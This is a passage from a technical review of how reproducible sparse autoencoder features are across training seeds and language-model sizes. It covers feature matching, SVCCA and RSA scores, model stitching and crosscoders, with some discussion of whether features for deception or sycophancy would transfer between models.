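Even when two models have the same width, the cosine between their feature directions may not show whether the features match. Models trained from different random weights need not use the same coordinates for the same things. Suppose one model has "apology" at (1, 0) and "regret" at (0.6, 0.8), and a second model has the same arrangement turned by 90 degrees, with "apology" at (0, 1) and "regret" at (−0.8, 0.6). The cosine between "apology" and "regret" is 0.6 in both models, but the cosine between the two models' "apology" directions is 0.

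In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) took two SAEs trained on the same model and randomly rotated the features of one, which preserves the angles between those features. Before the rotation, most features had a counterpart in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and afterwards none did.

To compare features across two models, researchers have to either use the features' activations, relative positions, descriptions or effects, or learn a translation between the models' activation spaces, or train one shared dictionary on both models.

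### One-to-one and many-to-one matching

Researchers still have to decide which features to pair, whatever similarity score they use. One-to-one matching gives every feature exactly one partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, usually with the Hungarian algorithm. Many-to-one matching pairs each feature with its most similar counterpart, even if that counterpart is already paired with another feature.

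The two can disagree about the same numbers. Suppose these are the cosines between two features from one dictionary and two from another:

| | "Apology" (second dictionary) | "Sympathy" (second dictionary) |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" (first dictionary) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| "Regret" (first dictionary) | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Under many-to-one matching, "sorry" and "regret" both match "apology", and both count as recurring at a threshold of 0.7. One-to-one matching can use "apology" only once, so it chooses the arrangement with the highest total similarity. Pairing "sorry" with "apology" and "regret" with "sympathy" gives a total of 1.2, while pairing "sorry" with "sympathy" and "regret" with "apology" gives 1.4. The second arrangement is therefore chosen, even though it separates "sorry" and "apology", the closest pair in the table, and only "regret" counts as recurring.

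One-to-one matching assumes that both dictionaries divide the model's activity equally finely. It also gives every feature a partner, even features with no counterpart, so the result means little without a threshold. Many-to-one matching doesn't need equal granularity, but it doesn't distinguish a counterpart from a broader feature that happens to be nearest. Its result also depends on the direction of matching, because the share of A's features found in B can differ from the share of B's found in A.

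The choice between the two rules hardly matters for two dictionaries of the same size on the same model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the two rules produced almost the same set of matched features, with an overlap of 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. The choice matters a great deal when the sizes differ, because one-to-one matching can't pair every feature in the larger dictionary. If one dictionary has 16,000 features and the other has 64,000, at least three quarters of the larger one goes unmatched, however similar the two are.

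### How much returns when only the seed changes

The seed determines the random numbers from which SAE training starts. If two seeds give different dictionaries for the same model, then some of the difference between a small model's dictionary and a large model's must also come from the seed. Any claim about the effect of model size therefore has to be judged against the difference between seeds.

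For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on Pythia-160M, a small open model. The SAEs read the output of a feedforward block, the part of a layer that transforms each token's vector separately, instead of the residual stream. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random seed differed. They matched the two SAEs' features one-to-one twice, once by encoder and once by decoder, and called a feature shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

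Two dictionaries trained with different seeds shared only 42% of their features. Across nine seeds, about 35% of a typical dictionary's features still appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, 30% were shared.

Features were less reproducible in Llama, the larger model, than in Pythia, but the Llama dictionary was also four times the size. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the language model. On Pythia-160M alone, overlap fell with a larger dictionary or more active features per token, and rose with longer training.

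Some of the unshared features, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 when another model used it to predict where the feature fires. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and fired on characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the model had no such feature.

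#### Stable features and shared regions

Comparing SAEs from two seeds shows what fraction of features recur, but gives little information about how reliably any particular feature does. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

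Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose this ratio because unstable features fire less often. Automatic descriptions of unstable features tended to be about spelling, such as words starting with "Tro", whereas those of stable features were more often about phrases or groups of related words.

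The unstable features lay in a region with fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones occupied, and that region recurred across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run divides up the same region differently. In three dimensions, for example, one run could learn three directions at right angles and another could learn the direction midway between them. That direction has a cosine of 0.58 with each of the three, so it would not count as a match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both runs found the same region. In an artificial data set with 20 true features squeezed into a plane, the SAEs recovered the plane, but the features they learned there reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

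Paulo and Belrose give another explanation, that the loss has many local optima and different seeds end up in different ones. Both explanations could be true. Better training might help a run stuck in a poor solution, but it wouldn't help if several ways of dividing a region are about equally good. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable fraction fell early in training, then levelled off, and was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens. This is more consistent with several divisions being about equally good.

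Feature stability also depends on the type of SAE. With an L1 penalty instead of TopK, 76–81% of features were stable and almost none were unstable, but the SAEs explained less of the variance (83–86%, compared with 89% for TopK at 64 active features). JumpReLU SAEs, the kind used in Gemma Scope, were in between, with 60–62% of features stable and 3–5% unstable.

In one control, they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights. The fraction of stable features fell sharply, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* cites a similar result, in which dictionaries of random features matched trained SAEs on automatic description and on two other standard tests. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that a feature will recur.

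#### Training data

Short training also makes dictionaries differ. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) uses Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion to compare SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, with a variant of TopK, the fraction of features shared with the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. With an L1 penalty, it rose from 28% to 47%.

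Reconstruction quality, by contrast, was close to the reference at 25 million tokens. So two SAEs can score similarly on this standard measure and still contain mostly different features.

This experiment varies the amount of data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the random seed. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random numbers. If they did, runs with different seeds would probably agree even less.

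The same examples show what a forced match looks like. A feature for the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions was paired with one for mathematical formatting and LaTeX code, and a feature for medical topics was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code. Only the pair with a high cosine had the same meaning in both dictionaries, which was comparative adjectives.

#### Neighbour crowding

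Lim and colleagues asked whether a single training run could show which SAE features are stable, since training many SAEs takes a lot of compute. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M from three seeds, and called a feature stable if both other runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. After a billion training tokens, 64% of features were stable with 64 active features per token, and 56% with 128. With 256, only 3% were stable, partly because most of the features were dead, but even among the live features only about 16% were stable.

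The best single predictor of a feature's stability was crowding, the average cosine between the feature and its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. More crowded features tended to be more stable. Crowding correctly distinguished a stable feature from an unstable one about 82% of the time, compared with 61% for how often the feature fires. All six statistics together reached 87%. The researchers had expected crowded features to be less stable, since a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to rotate. Their preferred explanation is that crowded regions hold important concepts, which every run devotes capacity to.

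In a crowded region, some direction may be close enough to pass the cosine test even if it isn't the same feature. Lim and colleagues checked this with the activation test. Matched features fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a median correlation of at most 0.03. The cosine and activation tests agree for these SAEs, but the study didn't test the features' effects.

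They also trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, always with a dictionary 16 times the model's width. The stable share was 64% at 70M, 67% at 160M and 56% at 410M, but the largest model's SAEs had only half as much training, so the drop may be unrelated to size. A classifier fitted on the smallest model predicted which features were stable in the larger two almost as well as classifiers fitted on those models.

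#### The baseline is a range

Published shares differ by a factor of more than 30, mostly for reasons unrelated to the language model.

| Study | Model | Features | Criterion | Share returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32K | Encoder and decoder, two seeds | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131K | Encoder and decoder, two seeds | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16K | Decoder, at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
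| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8K | Decoder, both of two other runs | 64% |

At one extreme, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that when an SAE with only 15 features was retrained from five seeds, an average of 93% of the features matched between runs. At the other, Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the same layer of Pythia-70M as Lim and colleagues and found that under 2% of the features were strictly shared across three seeds. Their criterion was stricter, but fewer than 10% matched even by decoder cosine alone.

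Adding a small penalty on the SAE's weights raised the strictly shared fraction to about 35% of live features. It also left most of the dictionary's features dead, with only 1,699 live at one setting, and Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the dictionary being a more suitable size. In steering trials, strengthening a feature had the effect expected from its description 13% of the time, compared with 6% without the penalty. Both rates are low, and without the penalty the quality of a feature's description hardly predicted whether steering would work, so the meaning and effect tests gave different results here too.

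Sharing a seed can also make SAEs appear to agree more than they should. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. They think earlier success in matching Gemma Scope features between neighbouring layers probably depended on this. Comparisons between other Gemma Scope dictionaries of equal size on one model may have the same problem.

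### Seeds and safety-relevant features

No published seed test appears to single out features for deception, harm, sycophancy or power-seeking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, reports that frequent and semantically clear features tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary. A feature for a model's own strategic lies would presumably be rare, and so might vary between seeds. But firing frequency was a weak predictor of stability in the Pythia experiments, and the unstable features of GPT-2 were mostly about spelling, unlike a deception feature. I would guess that a broad feature such as "texts about betrayal" usually survives a change of seed and that a narrow one often doesn't.

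The absence of a feature from a larger model's dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Suppose a smaller model has a feature for a concept, and there is a 50% chance that a larger model also represents that concept. Suppose also that an SAE finds a matching feature 30% of the time when the larger model represents the concept, which is the rate for Llama 3 8B, and never when it doesn't. If a search finds no match, the probability that the larger model represents the concept falls only to 41%. At a rate of 75%, the GPT-2 average, it falls to 20%.

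Features differ in how reproducible they are, and training more SAEs helps little with those that rarely appear. If the model initially has a 50% probability of containing a feature, and each seed has an independent 30% chance of finding it if it's there, five failures would lower that probability to 14%. For a feature that appears in only 5% of runs, five failures would leave it at about 44%. In such cases, searching for the region instead of the single direction would be more informative, because regions recur across runs even when the features inside them don't.

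If the test is strict, finding a match is stronger evidence than failing to find one. In the rotation experiment on Pythia, chance alone never produced a cosine of 0.7.

Some conclusions don't depend on any individual feature. *SALVE* (2025) describes ten autoencoders trained on the same classifier from different seeds. Each learned a distinct set of features, but across all ten, the same classes were easier to disrupt by suppressing a feature. Similarly, a claim such as "both models represent deception somewhere in this layer" could hold even if a claim about one particular feature didn't.

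For claims about particular features, the share that recurs between two models should be compared with the share that recurs between autoencoders trained on one model with different seeds. If 60% of a small model's features recur under a new seed and 45% have a counterpart in a larger model, then 55% have no counterpart, but the difference between the models can account for only 15 points of that. Both comparisons have to use the same activation, meaning or effect test, since the cosine isn't available between models. The repeated seeds in Gemma Scope 2 may be enough for a first version of this check on safety-relevant features.

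## How alike the feature spaces of smaller and larger models are

Cosine similarity can't compare features between models of different widths. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) therefore matched features by their activations, then used geometry to score how similarly the two models arrange them. They hypothesize that SAEs on different models may learn different features but arrange them so similarly that a rotation or another simple transformation would map one arrangement onto the other.

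### From two dictionaries to a list of pairs

Lan and colleagues first run both language models on the same web text and record every feature's activation on every token. They then match each feature of one model's SAE to the feature of the other's whose activations correlate with it most strongly. Both models have to split text into the same tokens, so the comparisons mostly stay within one family of models. The two pairs that differ clearly in size are Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B. Each Pythia SAE has 32,768 features and each Gemma SAE has 16,384, so dictionary size is the same within each pair.

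Every feature gets a partner this way, but many of the partners are poor matches. Lan and colleagues discard a pair if one of the five strongest activations of either feature falls on punctuation, a space, a line break or a padding token. They reason that a feature firing on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" may track names and one firing on the mark in "that cat ate!" may track food, but correlation could easily pair them. They also require paired features to share a word among their strongest tokens, drop correlations below 0.1, and drop pairs in which several features have the same partner.

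Filtering typically leaves about 20% of pairs, with a range of roughly 10% to 30%. For layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, removing punctuation and similar features left 8,170 of the 32,768 pairs, and then removing shared partners left 4,796, or 15% of the original pairs. All the similarity scores below are for the pairs that remained after filtering.

The filter probably works against safety-relevant features. The Gemma comparison used 22,500 tokens, so a feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens has about a 20% chance of firing in the sample. If it fires on a single token, it will correlate perfectly with any feature of the other model that fires only on that token. Tripling the sample for Pythia to 90,000 tokens left the overall scores much the same, but a sample of that size would still miss such a feature about 40% of the time. The shared-word rule also favours features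 tied to particular words. Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for treacherous turns was most active on stories of betrayal, which need not share any particular word.

### SVCCA and RSA

The surviving pairs form two tables, X for the smaller model and Y for the larger one. Row i of each table is the decoder direction of that model's feature in pair i. For the two Gemma models, X has 2,304 columns and Y has 3,584.

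SVCCA, or singular value canonical correlation analysis, first reduces each table to its main directions of variation, $U_X$ and $U_Y$. It then looks for a weighted sum of the columns of $U_X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $U_Y$ that rise and fall together across the pairs as closely as possible. Suppose one mixture of the small model's columns puts its features on a scale from everyday to technical. If some mixture of the large model's columns puts the partners on the same scale, the correlation is close to 1. The search continues with new mixtures, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is the average of the top k correlations:

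$$\text{SVCCA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i, \qquad \rho_i = \max_{a_i,\,b_i}\ \text{corr}\big(U_X a_i,\ U_Y b_i\big).$$

Because the weights $a_i$ and $b_i$ are free, rotating or stretching either model's space within the retained directions doesn't change the score.

RSA, or representational similarity analysis, works with distances. It lists the distance between every two features in the small model, does the same for their partners in the large model, and computes the rank correlation of the two lists:

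$$D_{ij}(X) = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert, \qquad \text{RSA} = \text{Spearman}\big(D(X),\, D(Y)\big).$$

Suppose that in the small model the distance from "apology" to "regret" is 1.0, from "apology" to "French text" 1.3, and from "regret" to "French text" 1.4. If the corresponding distances in the large model are 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, their order is the same and RSA is 1. If the last two are swapped, RSA falls to 0.5. Rotating a space or scaling it evenly leaves RSA unchanged, but stretching it along one axis does not.

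RSA is therefore stricter, and its scores are much lower. High dimensionality may also lower the scores. Two unrelated directions of length 1 in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always about 1.41 apart, so the ranking of most distances depends on tiny differences that noise can easily reverse.

To see what chance would give, Lan and colleagues shuffle the pairs, so that each feature gets a random partner, and recompute both scores.

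### Middle layers match best

Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Comparing these larger models takes longer, so Lan and colleagues ran only ten shuffles, for this one pair of layers. That is too few for a precise p-value, but the gap is too wide to plausibly be due to chance.

For Pythia, layers 2 and 3 of the smaller, six-layer model were most similar to layers 4 to 7 of the larger, twelve-layer model. Almost all pairs of layers were more similar than random pairing would produce (p ≤ 0.01), but no pair involving the first layer met this threshold. Lan and colleagues suggest that the first layer contains few distinct concepts to compare, and that features in the last layers may be too specific or complex to match well.

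Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, applied the same method to Gemma 2 2B and 9B and got much the same result. SVCCA peaked at 0.73, between layer 14 of the 2B model and layer 19 of the 9B model, and stayed between 0.64 and 0.71 across neighbouring middle layers. It was about 0.35 in the early layers and averaged 0.37 for layer 39 of the 9B model. RSA peaked at 0.22 and fell below 0.08 at the edges. Letting several features share a partner lowered the peak SVCCA only slightly, to 0.69. The two groups' agreement shows that the procedure is repeatable, but it is weaker evidence than independent confirmation because both groups used the same method and models.

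Son and colleagues found some of the highest activation correlations between early layers and between layer 22 of the 2B model and layer 39 of the 9B, even though SVCCA is low there. Lan and colleagues likewise report that a set of feature pairs with an average correlation of 0.6 can have an SVCCA of 0.03. In such layers, features can fire on the same tokens in both models but be arranged quite differently.

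Similarity scores clearly depend on much besides model size. Between Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version, SVCCA was 0.84 and RSA 0.25, and about half the pairs passed the filter. The scores for models that differ fourfold in size, including the 0.70, were only moderately lower, although fewer pairs passed. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B are the same size, but their SVCCA was only 0.3, with 7% of pairs kept. That comparison used a late layer and dictionaries of different sizes and designs, any of which could explain the low score.

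### Concept groups

Lan and colleagues also scored groups of features that belong to one concept. They had GPT-4 list keywords for each concept, removed the ambiguous ones by hand, and put a feature in a group if a keyword was among the five tokens that activated it most strongly. Their first check shuffled the pairs within a group to test whether the matching itself matters. Their second replaced the group with randomly chosen features to test whether any set of the same size would score as well. Every group passed the second check at every layer, so the table gives only the results of the first. The Pythia columns compare layer 3 of the 70m model with layer 5 of the 160m, and the Gemma columns compare layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B with layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B.

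| Group | Pythia: pairs | SVCCA | Shuffled | RSA | Gemma: pairs | SVCCA | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
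| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Smaller groups have higher shuffled scores because SVCCA can fit a few features partly by chance. In Pythia, all six groups still scored well above their shuffled scores. Month names had the highest RSA, 0.76, which is the only score the Pythia comparison gives for them.

The countries group in Gemma failed the shuffling check, with a p-value of 0.07. Both Gemma models in that comparison have about 2 billion parameters, so this isn't evidence that larger models represent countries differently. The group also had only 21 pairs, the fewest in either comparison, so a real similarity could easily have missed the 0.05 threshold. When Son and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with the 9B model, countries had an RSA of about 0.25 at the best layers, one of the higher scores they found for a single concept.

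The meaning of a score also depends on which features the group contains. In the Pythia emotions group, the most common keywords among the smaller model's features were "free" and "pain", with four features each, followed by "smile" with three. On the web, "free" often means "at no cost". The score of 0.83 therefore shows that the two models arrange features for certain words similarly, but not necessarily features for emotions. The same doubt would apply to a deception group built from words such as "lie" and "trick".

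Son and colleagues then merged groups. At layer 10 of both Gemma models, emotions merged with time scored an SVCCA of 0.62, compared with 0.13 for shuffled pairs, and nature merged with people scored 0.63, compared with 0.17. Countries merged with people scored only 0.03, below the shuffled score of 0.13. They reason that the models are unlikely to group countries with people during training, whereas the other combinations make sense.

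That explanation is weak, because countries and people seem at least as natural a combination as emotions and time. The failed combination also came from layers 10 and 19, while the successful ones came from other layers. SVCCA scores can be erratic too. One pair of Pythia layers scored 0.03, then 0.35 after Lan and colleagues removed feature pairs with shared partners. Son and colleagues had already removed such pairs for countries and people, but a single score this far below the shuffled one could still come from a quirk of the measure.

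They also built groups from phrases such as "happy child" instead of single words, but a lack of computing power limited them to one combination, emotions with time. When they compared layer 6 of the 2B model with layers 2 and 10 of the 9B model, this combination scored 0.27 and 0.53 respectively, against 0.02 for shuffled pairs. Most safety-relevant concepts take more than one word to express, so this extension is a useful step, but a single combination is weak evidence.

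### Controls within one model

Three controls help interpret the scores. For most of them, Lan and colleagues trained their own Pythia SAEs on 100 million tokens, while the public Pythia SAEs were trained on about 8 billion. Only 2% to 4% of pairs passed the filter with the SAEs they trained themselves, so the results below are based on few features.

On Pythia-70m, similarity scores between SAEs with 16K and 32K features, and between SAEs with 32K and 64K, showed no clear trend. Two comparisons across models paired a 16K-feature SAE on Pythia-70m with a 24K one on Pythia-160m, and a 32K one with a 49K one. SVCCA was moderately high at some layers and RSA was very low. In both comparisons, the larger model also had the larger dictionary.

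Lan and colleagues did not check for feature splitting, and the lack of a trend is little evidence for or against it. Suppose one dictionary has a broad feature for San Francisco and another has five narrower ones in its place. If each narrow feature is matched to its closest counterpart and several are matched to the broad feature, the filter removes those pairs. If the broad feature is matched to its closest counterpart instead, it is paired with one of the five and the other four are left out of the comparison. The score for the remaining features could be high in either case.

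An SAE compared with itself had a similarity of 0.99 to 1 at matching layers, as expected. Two SAEs trained on Pythia-70m from different seeds averaged only 0.376 at matching layers. Two SAEs trained from different seeds on a one-layer model of children's stories reached 0.94, with 13,073 of 16,384 feature pairs kept when matching in one direction. Training text also affected similarity. A public SAE and one trained for the study on different text had almost no similarity at two of the Pythia layers.

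The baseline between seeds for these measures could therefore be 0.38 or 0.94, depending on how well the SAEs are trained, and nobody seems to have measured it for Gemma. The 0.70 could be close to the highest value any two SAEs would reach, or well below it.

Lan and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on Pythia-70m with SAEs trained on a copy of the model whose weights were random, except for its table of word vectors. The random model's SAEs reconstructed its activations well, explaining 63% to 80% of the variance, but only 1% of pairs survived and the similarity scores were very low.

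This makes it unlikely that text statistics alone produce the similarity between trained models. A stricter test would compare two randomised models of different sizes, which might resemble each other even though neither resembles a trained model.

### Moving a tool from the small model to the large one

Son and colleagues' measurements don't support their conclusion that practitioners could build and test interpretability tools on the 2B model and then deploy them "unchanged" on the 9B. Taken literally, this is impossible, because a detector built for the 2B model takes 2,304 numbers per token and the 9B model produces 3,584. SVCCA avoids the mismatch by fitting the best weights for both models after the fact. A high score means that a good translation exists for the matched features taken together, but someone would still have to learn that translation and check it for the feature in question.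 The four fifths of features that typically fail the filter have no score. Neither group measured whether strengthening a matched feature has the same effect in both models.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned such translations. They took activations from two models on the same text and trained two affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus an offset), one from the smaller model's space to the larger's and one back. To use the 2B model's SAE on the 9B model, they mapped the 9B activation down, passed it through the SAE and mapped the result back up. For the Gemma pair, the transferred SAE left between 21% and 42% of the variance unexplained. It did better than a random SAE but clearly worse than one trained on the 9B model, partly because it can only read and write directions within a 2,304-dimensional part of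 the 9B model's 3,584-dimensional space.

The translation also worked much better from the larger model to the smaller one than in reverse. Feeding the 9B model's translated activations into the later layers of the 2B model raised the 2B's prediction loss by 8%, while feeding the 2B's translated activations into the 9B raised the 9B's loss by 39%. This is encouraging for monitoring, which only requires translating from larger to smaller. In Pythia, a classifier trained on the 70m model and applied to translated activations from the 160m model was about as accurate, averaged over eight data sets, as one trained directly on the 160m.

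However, an average over data sets can hide failures on particular concepts. Chen and colleagues sorted the features of GPT-2 small by whether they stayed active when another model rewrote a sentence to keep its structure but change its meaning. Features for structure, such as the last comma in a list, mostly transferred to GPT-2 medium. Features for meaning tended to transfer either well or hardly at all. The researchers suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mainly for more specific meanings. A transferred steering vector for changing the language of a reply worked well for some languages and badly for others. A deception feature would be a feature for meaning, and Chen and colleagues tested no safety-relevant features, so their results don't show whether it would transfer well.

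Moving a tool this way alters it and requires activations from both models on the same text, a trained map, and a test on the larger model. It may still save work. In Pythia, starting the larger model's SAE from the translated one instead of from random numbers cut the computation needed to reach a given quality by 30% to 50%. *SharedSAE* (2026) instead proposes training a single dictionary for several models, which avoids matching features afterwards.

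### The missing safety concepts and a wider range of sizes

Neither Lan and colleagues nor Son and colleagues tested a group of features for deception, harm, sycophancy or power-seeking. Lan and colleagues' keyword lists cover time, the calendar, month names, people, nature, emotions, countries and biology, and the closest keywords are words such as "guilt", "trust" and "spite" on the emotions list. No work from 2026 appears to have run this kind of comparison on safety-relevant SAE features either. DeLeeuw and colleagues used 8B and 70B Llama dictionaries that are closer in topic, but they did not match individual features between the two.

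Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, compared Gemma 2 models at 2B, 9B and 27B, in base and instruction-tuned form, without using SAEs. He had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, he averaged each model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the overall average and removed directions common in neutral text. He then compared the models' tables of similarities between emotions, much as RSA does. Agreement was between 0.992 and 0.996 in all nine comparisons of size or tuning, just below the 0.998 between one model and itself with resampled stories.

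These numbers can't be compared directly with an RSA of 0.2, because Hollowell used a cosine between the two tables instead of a rank correlation, and averaging over 1,200 stories removes most of the noise. Still, his result suggests that the models' own representations may be more alike than their SAE features, and that some of the mismatch between dictionaries comes from the SAEs.

His test of transfer is also more demanding than SVCCA, because he scored it on held-out emotions. He fitted a rigid map, allowing only rotation, reflection and a single change of scale, on four fifths of the emotions and used it to predict the rest. From the 2B base model to the 27B, the predicted vector for every held-out emotion was nearest to that emotion's actual vector, with a median cosine of 0.97.

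Simple word statistics do nearly as well, which is the main weakness of this result. Hollowell repeated the test with vectors built only from each model's word embeddings, before any layer had processed the text, and every held-out emotion still ranked first. He also split the story topics into two halves and matched 88% of the emotions between them using word counts alone. Stories about guilt use different words from stories about joy, and the vectors of any two models that read them will reflect that difference. A deception group would have the same problem, because both models could separate stories about liars from other stories without sharing any representation of their own lies.

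The emotion vectors did change with model size in one respect. The strongest direction, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, accounted for less of the variance in larger models (31.6% in the 2B base model, 29.8% in the 9B and 26.7% in the 27B). Its correlation with human ratings of pleasantness stayed at about 0.7. Larger models therefore spread emotions over more directions, although Hollowell had predicted the opposite.

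One concept, pain, has been tested across a wider range of model sizes. Hollowell cites Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), who extracted a direction for pain from 25 models and found that it separated painful sentences from matched ones about equally well in models from 2B to 72B parameters. This result shows that a single concept is detectable at every size tested, but not whether its relations to other concepts are similar across sizes.

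#### Shared training as an explanation

Gemma 2 2B and 9B may also be unusually alike because of how Google trained them. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), the smaller models learned by distillation, which means they learned to match the probabilities that a larger teacher model gave to every possible next token, rather than predicting only the actual next token. Hollowell notes that Google distilled the 2B and 9B models but trained the 27B from scratch. Distillation could have made the feature spaces of the 2B and 9B models more similar than those of independently trained models of the same sizes.

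There is some evidence against this explanation. In Hollowell's data, the 27B model agrees with the two distilled models almost as closely as they agree with each other. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes a direct test on a concept nearer to honesty, the arrangement of true and false statements by category in small models. The researchers predicted that distillation explained the arrangement the models shared, then added two models trained without a teacher. Those two ranked fifth and seventh of fourteen in how well they fitted the shared arrangement, both above Gemma 2 2B, which was distilled. Distillation therefore doesn't seem necessary for similar representations of truth, although nobody has run the equivalent test on SAE features.

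#### Comparing dictionaries across sizes

The choice of SAE can matter more than the size of the model. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined features that respond to one particular token. The share of such features differed 46-fold between SAE families and roughly tenfold between model sizes within a family. This is another reason not to mix SAE families when comparing model sizes. Across models, none of the features it compared had exactly matching tokens, but 24% corresponded in meaning.

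Researchers could now avoid that problem. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested how well feature labels hold up across languages, scripts and rewordings in Gemma 3 at 1B, 12B and 27B, and its main findings held at all three sizes. It used Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with 16,384 features each, the same design and similar sparsity. Researchers could use these dictionaries to run Lan and colleagues' matching procedure across a 27-fold range of model size while keeping dictionary size and design constant, on text with enough deception, flattery and threats for the relevant features to fire.

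## Training one dictionary on several models

When researchers match features between separately trained dictionaries, a poor match can mean that the language models differ, or only that the SAEs divided similar activity in different ways. Training a single dictionary on several models removes the second possibility. Each model still needs its own encoder and decoder, because the models' activation vectors differ in length, but all the models share one numbered list of features. Feature 812 in one model therefore corresponds to feature 812 in another without any matching, and researchers can directly test whether it activates on the same text and has the same effect in both models.

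### Crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues introduced this kind of shared dictionary, the crosscoder, in 2024. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) describes the version for two models that read the same text. Each model's encoder gives every feature a score. The crosscoder averages each feature's two scores and keeps the highest averages, which two decoders use to rebuild the models' activation vectors. Each feature therefore has one activation per token and two decoder directions, one in each model's space.

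With only one activation, a feature can't fire in one model and stay silent in the other, so the activation test is empty. Researchers compare the lengths of the two decoder directions instead:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}.$$

If the direction for "apology" has length 0.9 in model A and 0.1 in model B, then R is 0.9, and the feature mostly helps reconstruct model A's activations. A feature whose direction has the same length in both models has an R of 0.5.

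Crosscoders are biased towards shared features, so finding many of them is weak evidence that two models have the same features. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors for both models, so a feature that helps to reconstruct both models' activations usually lowers it more than a feature that helps with only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken made artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models, and found that crosscoders learned those 102 later than the others. When they trained a crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average R of 0.89, and even the most one-sided features still had some direction in the other model.

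### Universal SAEs

A crosscoder also needs all its models running to compute which features fire, which would be awkward for monitoring only one of them. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a dictionary for three vision models that learned from images in different ways (DinoV2, SigLIP and ViT). At each training step, one model, picked at random, encoded a batch of images, and every model's decoder was trained to reconstruct its own model's activation vectors from the resulting feature activations. After training, any of the three can encode alone, so a feature can fire in one model and not in another.

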